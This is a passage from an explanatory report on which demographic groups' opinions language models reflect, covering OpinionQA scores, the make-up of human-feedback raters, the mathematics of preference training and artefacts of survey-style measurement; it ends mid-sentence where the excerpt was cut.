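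This table gives the scores of six of the models with six of the groups. J1-grande-v2-beta is a further-trained version of j1-grande.

| Group | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (feedback) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 (feedback) | text-davinci-002 (feedback) | text-davinci-003 (feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.752 | 0.698 |
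| Income under $30,000 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |

People aged 65 and over had the lowest score of the four age groups with seven of the nine models. With text-ada-001 they tied for lowest with people aged 18 to 29, and with text-davinci-003 people aged 50 to 64 scored slightly lower. When the researchers repeated the test with the answer options shuffled, the oldest group scored lowest with all nine models. Widowed people and people who often attend religious services also had low scores. Widowed people tend to be old, so their low score may partly reflect their age.

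The age gap is consistent but small. Davinci scored 0.770 with people aged 65 and over and 0.795 with people under 30. On a four-point scale, matching davinci's answers to those of the older group would take the equivalent of moving 69 per cent of them by one step, compared with 61.5 per cent for the younger group. Davinci's answers were therefore nearly as far from young people's as from older people's.

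All four base models were closest to people with family incomes below $30,000, and their scores fell steadily as income rose, the opposite of what people who worry about over-representation would expect. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpenAI's feedback-trained models in general as closer to high-income people, but the scores support this only for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were closest to people with incomes of $100,000 or more. Text-ada-001 and text-davinci-001 were still closest to the lowest income band.

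The contrast is sharper for education. With the answer options shuffled, davinci was closer to people who had not finished high school (0.810) than to people with a postgraduate degree (0.784), while text-davinci-003 was closer to postgraduates (0.703) than to people who had not finished high school (0.664). The other base models followed davinci's pattern, and text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were also closest to postgraduates.

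The base models were closest to political moderates, and text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals. It scored 0.721 with liberals, 0.683 with conservatives and 0.661 with people who called themselves very conservative.

### What this does to the simple story

Davinci's answers were closest to those of people with the lowest incomes and the least schooling, even though it learned from text that passed GPT-3's quality filter, which appears to favour writing from urban and better-educated areas. The educated, well-off people who write most of the web may have had an advantage in the training data, but that did not by itself give davinci their views on these questions.

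Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they all learned from snapshots of the internet and so imitate similar groups of writers. That could explain why the models give similar answers, but not why those answers look more like poorer people's. People without degrees may write more of the web's opinionated text than the figures on websites and filters suggest. Critics have objected that base models' answers may be close to random, in which case the resemblance would reveal little about anyone's views.

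Age fits the simple account better, because the base models matched older people worst. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI had used almost no raters aged 65 or over in an earlier project, but that can't fully explain the age gap, which already existed in the base models. The gap was also smaller in OpenAI's feedback-trained models, mainly because their scores with younger people fell further. From davinci to text-davinci-003, the score fell by 0.095 with people under 30 and by 0.072 with people aged 65 and over.

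Among income groups, text-davinci-003 was closest to high earners, but its score with them was 0.708, down from 0.777 for the earlier davinci model. The score with the lowest earners fell further, from 0.801 to 0.692. Text-davinci-003 was less like every group than davinci was, and it was closest to liberal, educated and well-paid groups.

Human feedback training may explain some of the change between davinci and text-davinci-003, perhaps because many of the people who supplied the feedback were young graduates. But some of the change could come from a different base model. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002.

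AI21's pair is a better comparison because j1-grande-v2-beta started from j1-grande. The extra training made much less difference there. The lowest earners' lead over the highest earners shrank from 0.031 to 0.023 but did not reverse. The score with conservatives fell by 0.020 while the score with liberals barely changed, apparently a smaller version of OpenAI's political shift. But when the answer options were shuffled, the newer model was as close to conservatives as j1-grande was, and slightly further from liberals. Human feedback training therefore doesn't always push a model towards educated, high-income people. The effect may depend on who gives the feedback and how the developer uses it.

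### One answer instead of a spread

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. Real groups of people almost never agree that closely. For example, the model's approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99 per cent, higher than any large group of Democrats would give him.

The model may have given the most common answers of some group, but too consistently. To test this, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's opinion distribution until nearly all of it was on the most popular answer. They then compared the models with these exaggerated groups on contentious topics. Text-davinci-003 came close to the exaggerated liberals and moderates, and matched them much better than it matched the real ones. The researchers describe the result as almost a caricature.

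The model's low scores may therefore arise because it leans towards an answer other than the group's most common one, or because it gives only the most common answer and leaves out everyone who chose another. If 55 per cent of older people hold one view and 45 per cent hold another, a model that always gives the majority's answer leaves out nearly half of them. Comparing only each group's most common answer would miss this, and would make text-davinci-003 appear highly representative of Democrats.

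### Does the lean hold across topics?

An average over 1,498 questions can hide that a model leans toward different groups on different topics. Santurkar and colleagues therefore split the questions into 23 broad topics. For each trait, they found the group a model was closest to overall, then calculated the share of topics on which it was also closest to that group. A model that was closest to the same group on every topic would score 1. Averaged across the traits, scores ranged from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.62 for ada. The researchers call these scores fairly low and describe the models' views as a patchwork. For instance, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion.

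Education was the main exception, because OpenAI's later feedback-trained models stayed close to well-educated people across topics. Closeness was less consistent for other traits, which gives some support to Boelaert and colleagues' rival account that models' errors have no steady direction.

### Telling a model whom to represent

A user could ask a model for the views of a particular group. Santurkar and colleagues tested this kind of steering with 22 groups and 500 questions on which groups often disagree. They used three types of prompt. One named the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, another named it in a short self-description, and the third told the model to answer as a member of the group. For each question, they kept the prompt that brought the model closest to the group's real answers.

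This test is generous because choosing the best of three prompts requires knowing how the group answered. An ordinary user wouldn't know that, so they would have to pick one prompt and would probably get a worse match.

Steering brought every model except ada somewhat closer to the groups it was told to represent, but scores rose by similar amounts for different groups, so the gaps between groups remained. When steered, davinci scored 0.873 with people on incomes below $30,000 and 0.841 with those on $100,000 or more. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.733 and 0.740 with the same groups. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest remaining gaps, scoring 0.803 and 0.805. The Stanford HAI brief gives the example of a model that starts out closer to liberals than to conservatives. Steering brings it closer to whichever group it is told to represent, but it still represents liberals better.

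Some of the improvement may have been unrelated to the groups. In a separate check on the same 500 questions, the researchers added a general instruction to read the question carefully and select one option, and davinci's score with the public as a whole rose from 0.793 to 0.844. That rise is about twice the gap between davinci's scores with the youngest and oldest people. The ranking of groups stayed broadly the same under different wordings, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the scores themselves.

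The steering test included people with low incomes and people who had not finished high school, but no age groups. So it doesn't show whether telling a model to answer as a 74-year-old would have brought it closer to older people's views.

### Limits of the study

The questions are in English and the respondents all live in the United States, so Santurkar and colleagues apply their conclusions only to that country. They also note that people sometimes give pollsters answers that sound respectable, which would distort the human responses used in the comparison. They don't treat a perfect score as a goal, since a model that matched a group exactly would also reproduce its prejudices.

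The multiple-choice format is a more serious problem for studying chatbots. A pensioner who asks a chatbot about a bank counter closing gets several paragraphs, not a letter from A to D. A model could favour one option in a survey yet discuss the same subject evenly, or decline to choose and then write a slanted essay. Santurkar and colleagues mention other research in which feedback-trained models also leaned liberal outside this format, but they leave open how far their own results apply to open-ended answers.

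The models are also out of date. OpenAI scheduled all six of its models in the study for shutdown on 4 January 2024, according to a company notice quoted in the forum post *PSA*. The scores describe how some models behaved in the early 2020s and may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

The study has no result for rural people because its only geographical trait is the region where a respondent lives (Northeast, Midwest, South or West). No model's scores differed by more than 0.009 between regions, but each region contains both big cities and remote farmland, so this is almost no evidence about a gap between rural and urban people.

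At least one of the surveys could probably have supplied the missing comparison. Pew Research Center surveyed 6,251 adults for *What Unites and Divides Urban, Suburban and Rural Communities* (2018) between 26 February and 11 March 2018, and asked them whether their community was urban, suburban or rural. One of OpinionQA's 15 surveys, which contributed 98 questions, has the same dates, the same number of respondents and "community types" among its subjects.

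## Who supplies the human feedback, and how does it change a model's views?

Text-davinci-003's views were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-paid Americans, while the views of OpenAI's earlier base model were not. If human feedback training caused part of that shift, it did so because of who gave the feedback, how the training used their choices, or both.

### The raters

OpenAI published an unusually full description of its raters in 2022, with the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT. It had hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's own (Ouyang et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 14 were under 35, none was 65 or over, and 17 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent and Americans only 17 per cent, so the raters can't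 simply have passed on the opinions of well-off Americans. OpenAI had also selected contractors partly for how well their judgements agreed with those of its researchers.

Companies rarely publish figures on the people who rate their current chatbots, so most of what outsiders know about raters comes from research datasets. The best documented is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models and score the answers, and they linked every score to a profile of the person who gave it. The profile covers traits such as age, education, employment and religion, but not income or rural residence. The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the researchers describe the whole pool as skewed towards white, Western and educated people.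 They also point out that everyone in it was an active internet user who had chosen to do paid online tasks.

For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Balancing by age should bring in more older raters than OpenAI had in 2022, but it doesn't ensure that those raters resemble other people their age.

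A British survey suggests how far people on online recruitment sites might differ from the wider public. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults through Prolific, the site that supplied PRISM's participants. The sample matched the British population on age, gender and region, but 92.7 per cent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent in a 2026 Ipsos poll for the BBC that they cite. Of the Prolific sample, 58.9 per cent had a degree and 89 per cent rated their digital skills as good or very good. A 74-year-old on Prolific counts towards the quota for older people, but she is already comfortable working online.

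A rater's background may matter little for some kinds of judgement. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better of two actions in a series of scenarios. Their tendency to favour actions that displayed a given trait was consistent across all the demographic groups recorded. The result may well differ for questions known to divide demographic groups, such as those in opinion surveys.

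### Users as a source of feedback

Developers can also learn from the people who use their products. Users rate responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some companies train on conversations, depending on their policies and the user's settings. People who don't use chatbots contribute nothing this way. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, argue that developers who focus on existing users will miss tasks and needs that matter more to non-users.

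In the United States, chatbot use varies most by age. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of adults under 30 used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 per cent of those aged 50 to 64, and 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Adults aged 65 and over are about a third as likely as those under 30 to use a chatbot, although they are nine-tenths as likely to be online. Full results from the same poll, Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show that 16 per cent of adults use chatbots several times a day or more, and these people probably supply most of the conversations. Among non-users, 60 per cent gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 29 per cent gave not knowing how.

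Surveys differ on how much AI use varies with income and education. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found only small gaps. For *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) surveyed a panel of 12,224 US residents in two waves spanning a year. They found marked gaps in use by age, education and income, and many of the gaps they measured seemed to be widening. Bailey's *Who Benefits From AI?* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures that also show large gaps. The table compares the Elon figures with those from Pew and the Census Bureau.

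| Survey | Measure | Lower income | Higher income | Less schooling | More schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University, January 2025 | Ever use language models | 53% (under $50,000) | 57% ($100,000 or more) | 48% (high school or less) | 58% (college degree) |
| Pew, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots | 41% (lower-income) | 66% (upper-income) | not given | not given |
| Census Bureau, 2026 | Used AI in the last two months | 42% (under $25,000) | 77% ($150,000 or more) | 33% (no high school diploma) | 75% (bachelor's degree) |

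The surveys disagree partly because they group people differently. The Census figures compare the extremes, which makes the gaps look wider, while the Elon survey put everyone with an income under $50,000 together. The Elon survey was also small, with usage rates based on 939 people, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center. If those people divided evenly into three education groups, the difference between any two groups would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The true gap between college graduates and people with a high school education or less could then be from 2 to 18 points. The survey also put overall use at 52 per cent, higher than Pew found a year later with more than five times as many people, so its sample or its question probably led to an unusually high count of users. The larger surveys are better evidence, and they point to substantial gaps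 by income and education.

The income gap also depends on the product. A poll of Americans by the research organisation Epoch AI and Ipsos in March and April 2026 found that 60 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users lived in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with about 50 per cent of all adults. The share was 80 per cent for Claude, though this is based on only 201 users, and 37 per cent for Meta AI. Two companies that used the same method to learn from their own users would therefore learn from quite different groups of people.

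British evidence is more limited. Enock and Margetts found that among people who used chatbots at least weekly, younger adults were more likely to use them for every purpose in the survey, from factual searches to role-play. More educated people were more likely to use them for practical tasks but not for social ones. Nearly everyone in the sample already used chatbots, so the survey can't show how large the gaps are in the whole population. Bailey cites a poll of American and British workers in which more than 60 per cent of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16 per cent of lower earners.

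Rural use of chatbots is the least documented. Pew's published breakdown covers gender, ethnicity, age, income and party, but not type of community. The closest figure comes from a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which reports that 43 per cent of skilled farmers and factory workers used language models, nine points below the average for all adults. That group includes many urban factory workers and leaves out most rural people, so the figure is a poor measure of rural use.

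Users' conversations differ in style as well as in number. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) asked 1,000 British and American participants to place themselves on a ten-rung social ladder, and collected 6,482 of their recent prompts. Prompts from people on the bottom three rungs averaged 27.0 words, compared with 22.3 in the middle and 18.4 on the top three. People on the lower rungs used more concrete language and wrote "hello" and "thank you" more often. They used chatbots more for entertainment and general knowledge, while people higher up used them more for coding, data analysis and writing.

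Bassignana and colleagues suggest that people from higher classes write shorter prompts because they have larger vocabularies, but their tests found no significant class difference in how varied the words were. The classes also used chatbots for different tasks, which could explain some of the difference in length. Since people from higher classes used chatbots more often, a developer who trained on a random sample of conversations would collect more of their requests, written in their style. The participants were recruited through Prolific, and the researchers expect the differences to be larger in the general population.

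Feedback from volunteers can also change which model seems best. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and some open models ranked much higher. PRISM's participants were more varied, but they also talked more about values and controversies and less about coding, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from who was voting.

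### How many preferences become one voice

Human feedback training usually begins with people choosing between two answers. Suppose 100 raters see a question about a bank closing its last counter in an area. Answer A describes online banking as progress, and answer B is in favour of keeping the counter. Of the 100 raters, 70 choose A and 30 choose B.

Developers then train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, called the reward. The standard formula, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, traces to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952, turns two rewards into the chance that a rater prefers A:

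chance of choosing A = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. The chance depends only on the difference between them, so adding the same amount to both leaves the chance unchanged.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters chose response A over response B, and p is the predicted chance of choosing A, the algorithm minimises −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p = 0.7. The gap between the two rewards is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At this point the reward model still reflects the disagreement, since the 70–30 split can be recovered from the gap.

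In the last step, the developers adjust the language model to earn a high average reward. They also subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with, because a model that chases reward alone can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. The weight of the penalty is usually written β. For two possible answers, the best solution is

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(gap/β)

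The table applies this to the 70 to 30 split. In one column the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, and in the other it gives A only 10 per cent.

| Penalty weight β | Factor multiplying the odds | Probability of A, starting from 50% | Probability of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,784 | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 38% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 21% |

If the starting model favours both answers equally and the weight is 1, the trained model reproduces the split among the raters. With a weight of 0.1, its answers almost never reflect the view of the 30 per cent who wanted the counter defended, and the starting model's views have little effect. This may help explain why text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one answer to most survey questions.

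In practice, developers stop training before reaching the exact solution to this calculation. The reward model also applies what it has learned from one question to others, so raters' preferences about tone or length can affect answers about banking. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which aims at the same solution but adjusts the language model directly from the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

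Suppose 60 per cent of people under 65 prefer answer A, while 70 per cent of older people prefer B. If A and B start out equally likely, the weight is 0.1 and no raters are older, the same formula gives A a final probability of 98 per cent. If a fifth of raters are older, A's support among raters falls to 54 per cent and its final probability to 83 per cent. B becomes more likely than A only when more than a third of raters are older. In this example, a pool that mirrored the population would make the model less one-sided, but the model would still usually give older people the answer most of them reject.

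A 70 to 30 vote can come from two camps with opposing views, but it would also arise if 40 per cent of raters all preferred A and the other 60 per cent had no view and picked at random. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that feedback contains many such non-opinions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing raters for quality control can therefore change a model's values as much as recruitment does, particularly if one group's raters are removed more often.

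Standard checks would probably miss a skewed pool of raters. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. If those comparisons come from the same raters, the model can score well while reproducing their peculiarities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this objection about raters' moods, but it also applies to their backgrounds.

Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts and asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, to choose among answers that expressed different values. People's choices varied widely within each country. The researchers also tested 21 models, whose answers in English almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. This range covered only 41 per cent of the human preferences. In 60 to 80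 per cent of cases, four answers from the same model did not include any that emphasised tradition or any that emphasised security. A religious pensioner who asks for comfort after a death might prefer a reply that mentions her faith, but she can't choose one if the model never offers it. Adding more raters like her would not fix this on its own.

### What happens when the raters change

The most direct test is to train the same model on different people's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, with 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. The participants read answers that a model without safety training had given to questions about gender, and rated them on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained seven models separately on equal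 numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Training on women's ratings made answers about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's.

In all three comparisons, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings did better on the quality being rated. Liberals, for instance, had rated the original answers as less emotionally aware than conservatives had, and the model trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness. This doesn't mean that liberals are better judges of emotion, because stricter ratings may simply give a model more to correct. The final scores also came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and may match some groups'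 judgments of emotional awareness more closely than others'.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained models, while replacing the ratings with a majority vote reduced it by 15.8. That 8.4-point difference is larger than any gap between rater groups.

The researchers did not compare models trained on older and younger people's ratings because age had no consistent effect on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness. However, participants aged 51 to 60 rated the answers as markedly less helpful than the youngest participants did. The researchers also say their sample contained too few older adults. They did not compare raters by income, education or rural residence.

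Kirk and colleagues varied who chose a model rather than who trained it. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 PRISM participants, let each group pick its favourite of the 21 models, and measured how well the choice suited other people. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Models picked by groups of 100 American men suited the country less well than those picked by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better than representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. No model was the favourite of a majority, and the most popular had a 45 per cent chance of being an American participant's top choice when shown with three others.

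These experiments make it plausible that young graduates pulled OpenAI's models towards their own views, but there is evidence that this does not hold generally. Elle tested seven openly available reward models on 493 of the OpinionQA questions by converting the reward for each answer into a probability. The results came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high. The ranking of income groups by closeness was similar across all seven models, while the ranking of education groups varied more.

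That is close to the pattern in OpenAI's and AI21's base models, and nearly the reverse of text-davinci-003's. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so the lean may have survived from pretraining. Rewards for bare survey options may also be a poor guide to how the reward models would judge full answers. Under the formula above, the size of the reward gap affects how far the chatbot moves, so Elle isn't quite right that any two reward models that rank answers in the same order would train identical chatbots. Still, the results show that reward models trained on human feedback do not automatically favour educated people.

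### Written principles and AI raters

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now use language models for part of the work. *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, described an early version of this method. The developers write a list of principles, such as a preference for the less harmful answer. A model drafts answers, criticises them using one of the principles and rewrites them. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers train a reward model on those choices, just as they would on human choices.

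The people who write the principles now have great influence. Ali and colleagues object that small groups of developers often set these norms, and that fixing them in advance bypasses public disagreement. PRISM suggests that people would disagree more about values than about accuracy. Nearly all its participants thought it important that a model be factual, and the average ratings for this and similar qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged 54, with widely spread answers. A developer could probably write a principle about accuracy that almost everyone would accept, but not one about whether to affirm a user's religious beliefs.

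General principles also leave a lot to the AI rater's judgement. If a principle favours the more respectful answer, the rater's training determines whether it counts plain advice to a pensioner as respectful or condescending. That training includes web text and human feedback, so the preferences of earlier human raters may persist in models that no human has rated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that such traits could pass from model to model and become harder to trace, but it does not measure this.

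It's not clear which groups AI raters resemble most. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models' content-moderation judgements with those of human annotators from ten demographic groups. On the same dataset, different models most resembled different groups. A developer who switches AI raters may therefore unknowingly change which groups' judgements the feedback reflects.

An AI rater can also remove disagreement from the data before the reward model is trained on it. A hundred people might split 70 to 30 over the bank counter, but a single model that applies the same principle in the same way could choose answer A in all 100 comparisons. The formula then sets no upper limit on the reward gap, which keeps growing until the developers stop training or another constraint limits it. Recording the AI rater's probability for each answer instead of its final choice would preserve the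 disagreement, but only if those probabilities reflected how people disagree.

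## Could the measured skew come from the way models are questioned?

Most of the evidence on whose views models express comes from multiple-choice surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that these surveys can make a model look closer to one group than to another even if it has no view. On their account, models seem to best represent the groups whose answers are spread most evenly across the options.

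The researchers put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-4. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option letter, as Santurkar and colleagues had done with OpinionQA, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and income. A model has no sex or income, but if its answers reflected a population, their distribution should vary from question to question as it does for people. People split almost evenly on sex, for example, while most say they have not given birth in the past year.

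### The pull of the letter A

All the models favoured the option labelled A, and the smallest did so most strongly. In the researchers' illustration, a model gives A about 80 per cent of the probability on the childbirth question, whether A stands for "yes" or "no". The model seems to describe a country where most people had a baby last year when A is "yes", and one where few did when A is "no". Averaging the two orderings puts "yes" at close to 50 per cent.

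The researchers suspected that models favour A because it often begins an English sentence. They tested this by relabelling option B as "I", another common opening word, and small models then favoured I. When the labels were about equally common as opening letters, models favoured particular letters somewhat less, but the position of an answer in the list mattered more.

Survey respondents also tend to favour options near the top of a list, but the models preferred the option labelled A even when it wasn't first. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports more resemblance between models and people. The study made ten kinds of change to the wording and answer options of a values survey, and ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models.

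To cancel these habits, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options. The base models' answers were then spread almost perfectly evenly across the options on every question, regardless of model size. The answers of models with further training varied more between questions, but all stayed closer overall to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

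### How a model with no view can seem to take sides

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 25 per cent to each of four ordered answers, whatever the question. The table compares this model with two invented groups, using the representativeness score from OpinionQA.

| | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth | Distance from the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | | |
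| Divided group | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 1 − 0.15/3 = 0.95 |
| One-sided group | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.05 | 1 − 1.05/3 = 0.65 |

The model scores 0.30 higher with the divided group and so appears to represent it far better, although it would have given the same answers to any other question. Davinci's scores with the youngest and oldest Americans differed by only 0.025, so a small difference in how evenly two groups are divided could produce a gap of that size.

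Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then ran openly available models on the OpinionQA questions. Every model's answers were closer to an even spread across the options than to the answers of any of the 60 groups, and groups with more evenly spread answers scored higher. People with low incomes had the most even answers of any income group. People aged 65 and over had the least even answers of any age group, and widowed people had the least even of any marital status.

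That matches what Santurkar and colleagues found in base models, which were closest to the lowest earners and, in general, furthest from older people. It also explains why base models from two companies agreed so closely, even if they had not learned from similar writers. The scores are therefore poor evidence that base models share low earners' views or neglect older people's. The models could still lean slightly toward some groups, but this would not be visible in these scores. The same problem may affect Elle's finding that reward models were closest to people with low incomes and less schooling, because similar rewards for every option convert into nearly even probabilities.

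The explanation hasn't been tested directly on davinci's opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their OpinionQA tests because of the cost. But they gave the census questions to GPT-3, the model behind davinci, and it behaved like the other base models.

### Can this explain the shift after feedback training?

Spreading answers evenly across the options can't explain text-davinci-003's results, because that model usually settled on a single answer. Its ranking of income and education groups was also nearly the reverse of davinci's, and two models that both answered evenly would produce the same ranking.

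Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the measured skew could instead come from models' tendency to pick certain answer letters or positions. On the OpinionQA questions, three models with further training (Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct) did not at first follow the pattern in which a model matches a group more closely the more evenly that group's answers are spread across the options. Once the researchers averaged over answer orders, the three followed it as their base models did. But text-davinci-003 still matched postgraduates most closely when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options, so this tendency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

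A model's certainty could also shift its scores. Suppose a model puts all its probability on the first answer, which is the most popular in both groups in the table. Its distance from the divided group is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.35, for a score of 0.55. Its distance from the one-sided group is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.45, for a score of 0.85. This model is closer to the one-sided group, whereas the model that answered evenly was closer to the divided group, although neither model's answers reflect a view that one group holds and the other rejects.

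High earners' answers are less evenly spread across the options than low earners', so text-davinci-003's growing certainty could have moved it towards high earners. Certainty should also have moved it towards older people, and the gap between the youngest and oldest groups did shrink, from 0.025 to 0.002. It is unclear how much of the shift certainty explains, because it brings a model closer to a group with one-sided answers only when the model picks an answer that the group favours.

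The political lean is harder to attribute to the way models are questioned, because text-davinci-003 also came close to Santurkar and colleagues' exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates, and the exaggerated groups hardly differed in how evenly their answers were spread.

### Errors that favour no group

*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert and colleagues, 2025) finds that models' answers are strongly biased and vary little on each topic, but that the direction of the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. An earlier version of the paper describes this as reaching a different small region of "social space" with every question. A model might answer like a retired farmer on pensions and like a young graduate on immigration, and no group would gain overall. Boelaert and colleagues therefore reject both of the usual views, that models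 can stand in for the public and that their answers lean towards particular social groups.

This and the even-spread objection can both be true of the same model, though they seem to conflict because a model's answers vary too little in one account and too much in the other. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer every time under any one ordering of the options, but its answers are spread perfectly evenly once a researcher averages over all the orderings.

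Base models spread their probability across answers more evenly than chatbots do. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured this spread over five answers, from 0 for a single answer to 1 for a perfectly even spread. Base models averaged 0.919, and models trained to follow instructions averaged 0.274. The even-spread objection therefore applies most directly to base models, and Boelaert and colleagues' account describes chatbots better.

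*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, supports the claim that models' leanings depend on the topic. It reports different patterns of bias on electoral questions than on issues such as climate change. But a lean that varies by topic isn't necessarily random. If churchgoers wrote most of the text about religion and programmers wrote most of the text about technology, a model could lean towards different people on each subject purely because of who wrote the text. Random errors also wouldn't explain why OpenAI's later models stayed close to well-educated people across the topics in OpinionQA.

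### What a model says and what it can report

Researchers can ask a model to answer as a member of a group, or to estimate what share of the group would give each answer. A model might estimate that 70 per cent of older villagers support a bus subsidy but choose "oppose" when told to answer as one of them.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the probabilities models give to option letters with the percentages they write out, using questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. The paper calls the first a model's behaviour and the second its knowledge. When the researchers told three models which country's people to represent, the most likely answer differed between the two measures for 37 per cent of questions.

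The written percentages were closer to real opinion, with average representativeness scores between 0.843 and 0.875, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the letter probabilities. The two methods were about equally good at identifying a country's most popular answer. The written percentages scored higher mostly because the letter probabilities were far too concentrated. On a 0-to-1 scale of evenness, people's answers averaged 0.766, the written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the letter probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51.

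Written percentages are therefore slightly too even, and the original objection applies to them too. When Liu and colleagues asked Olmo 3.1 for percentages without naming a country, Mongolians ranked second-closest to the model among the people of 66 countries and regions, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options. The researchers then blended the written percentages with the letter probabilities, choosing the mix so that the most likely answer usually matched the model's behaviour, and Mongolia fell to tenth. They don't rule out that some of the model's opinions really resemble Mongolians'.

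Another safeguard is to give no credit for an even guess. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use a score that can be written, in simplified form, as:

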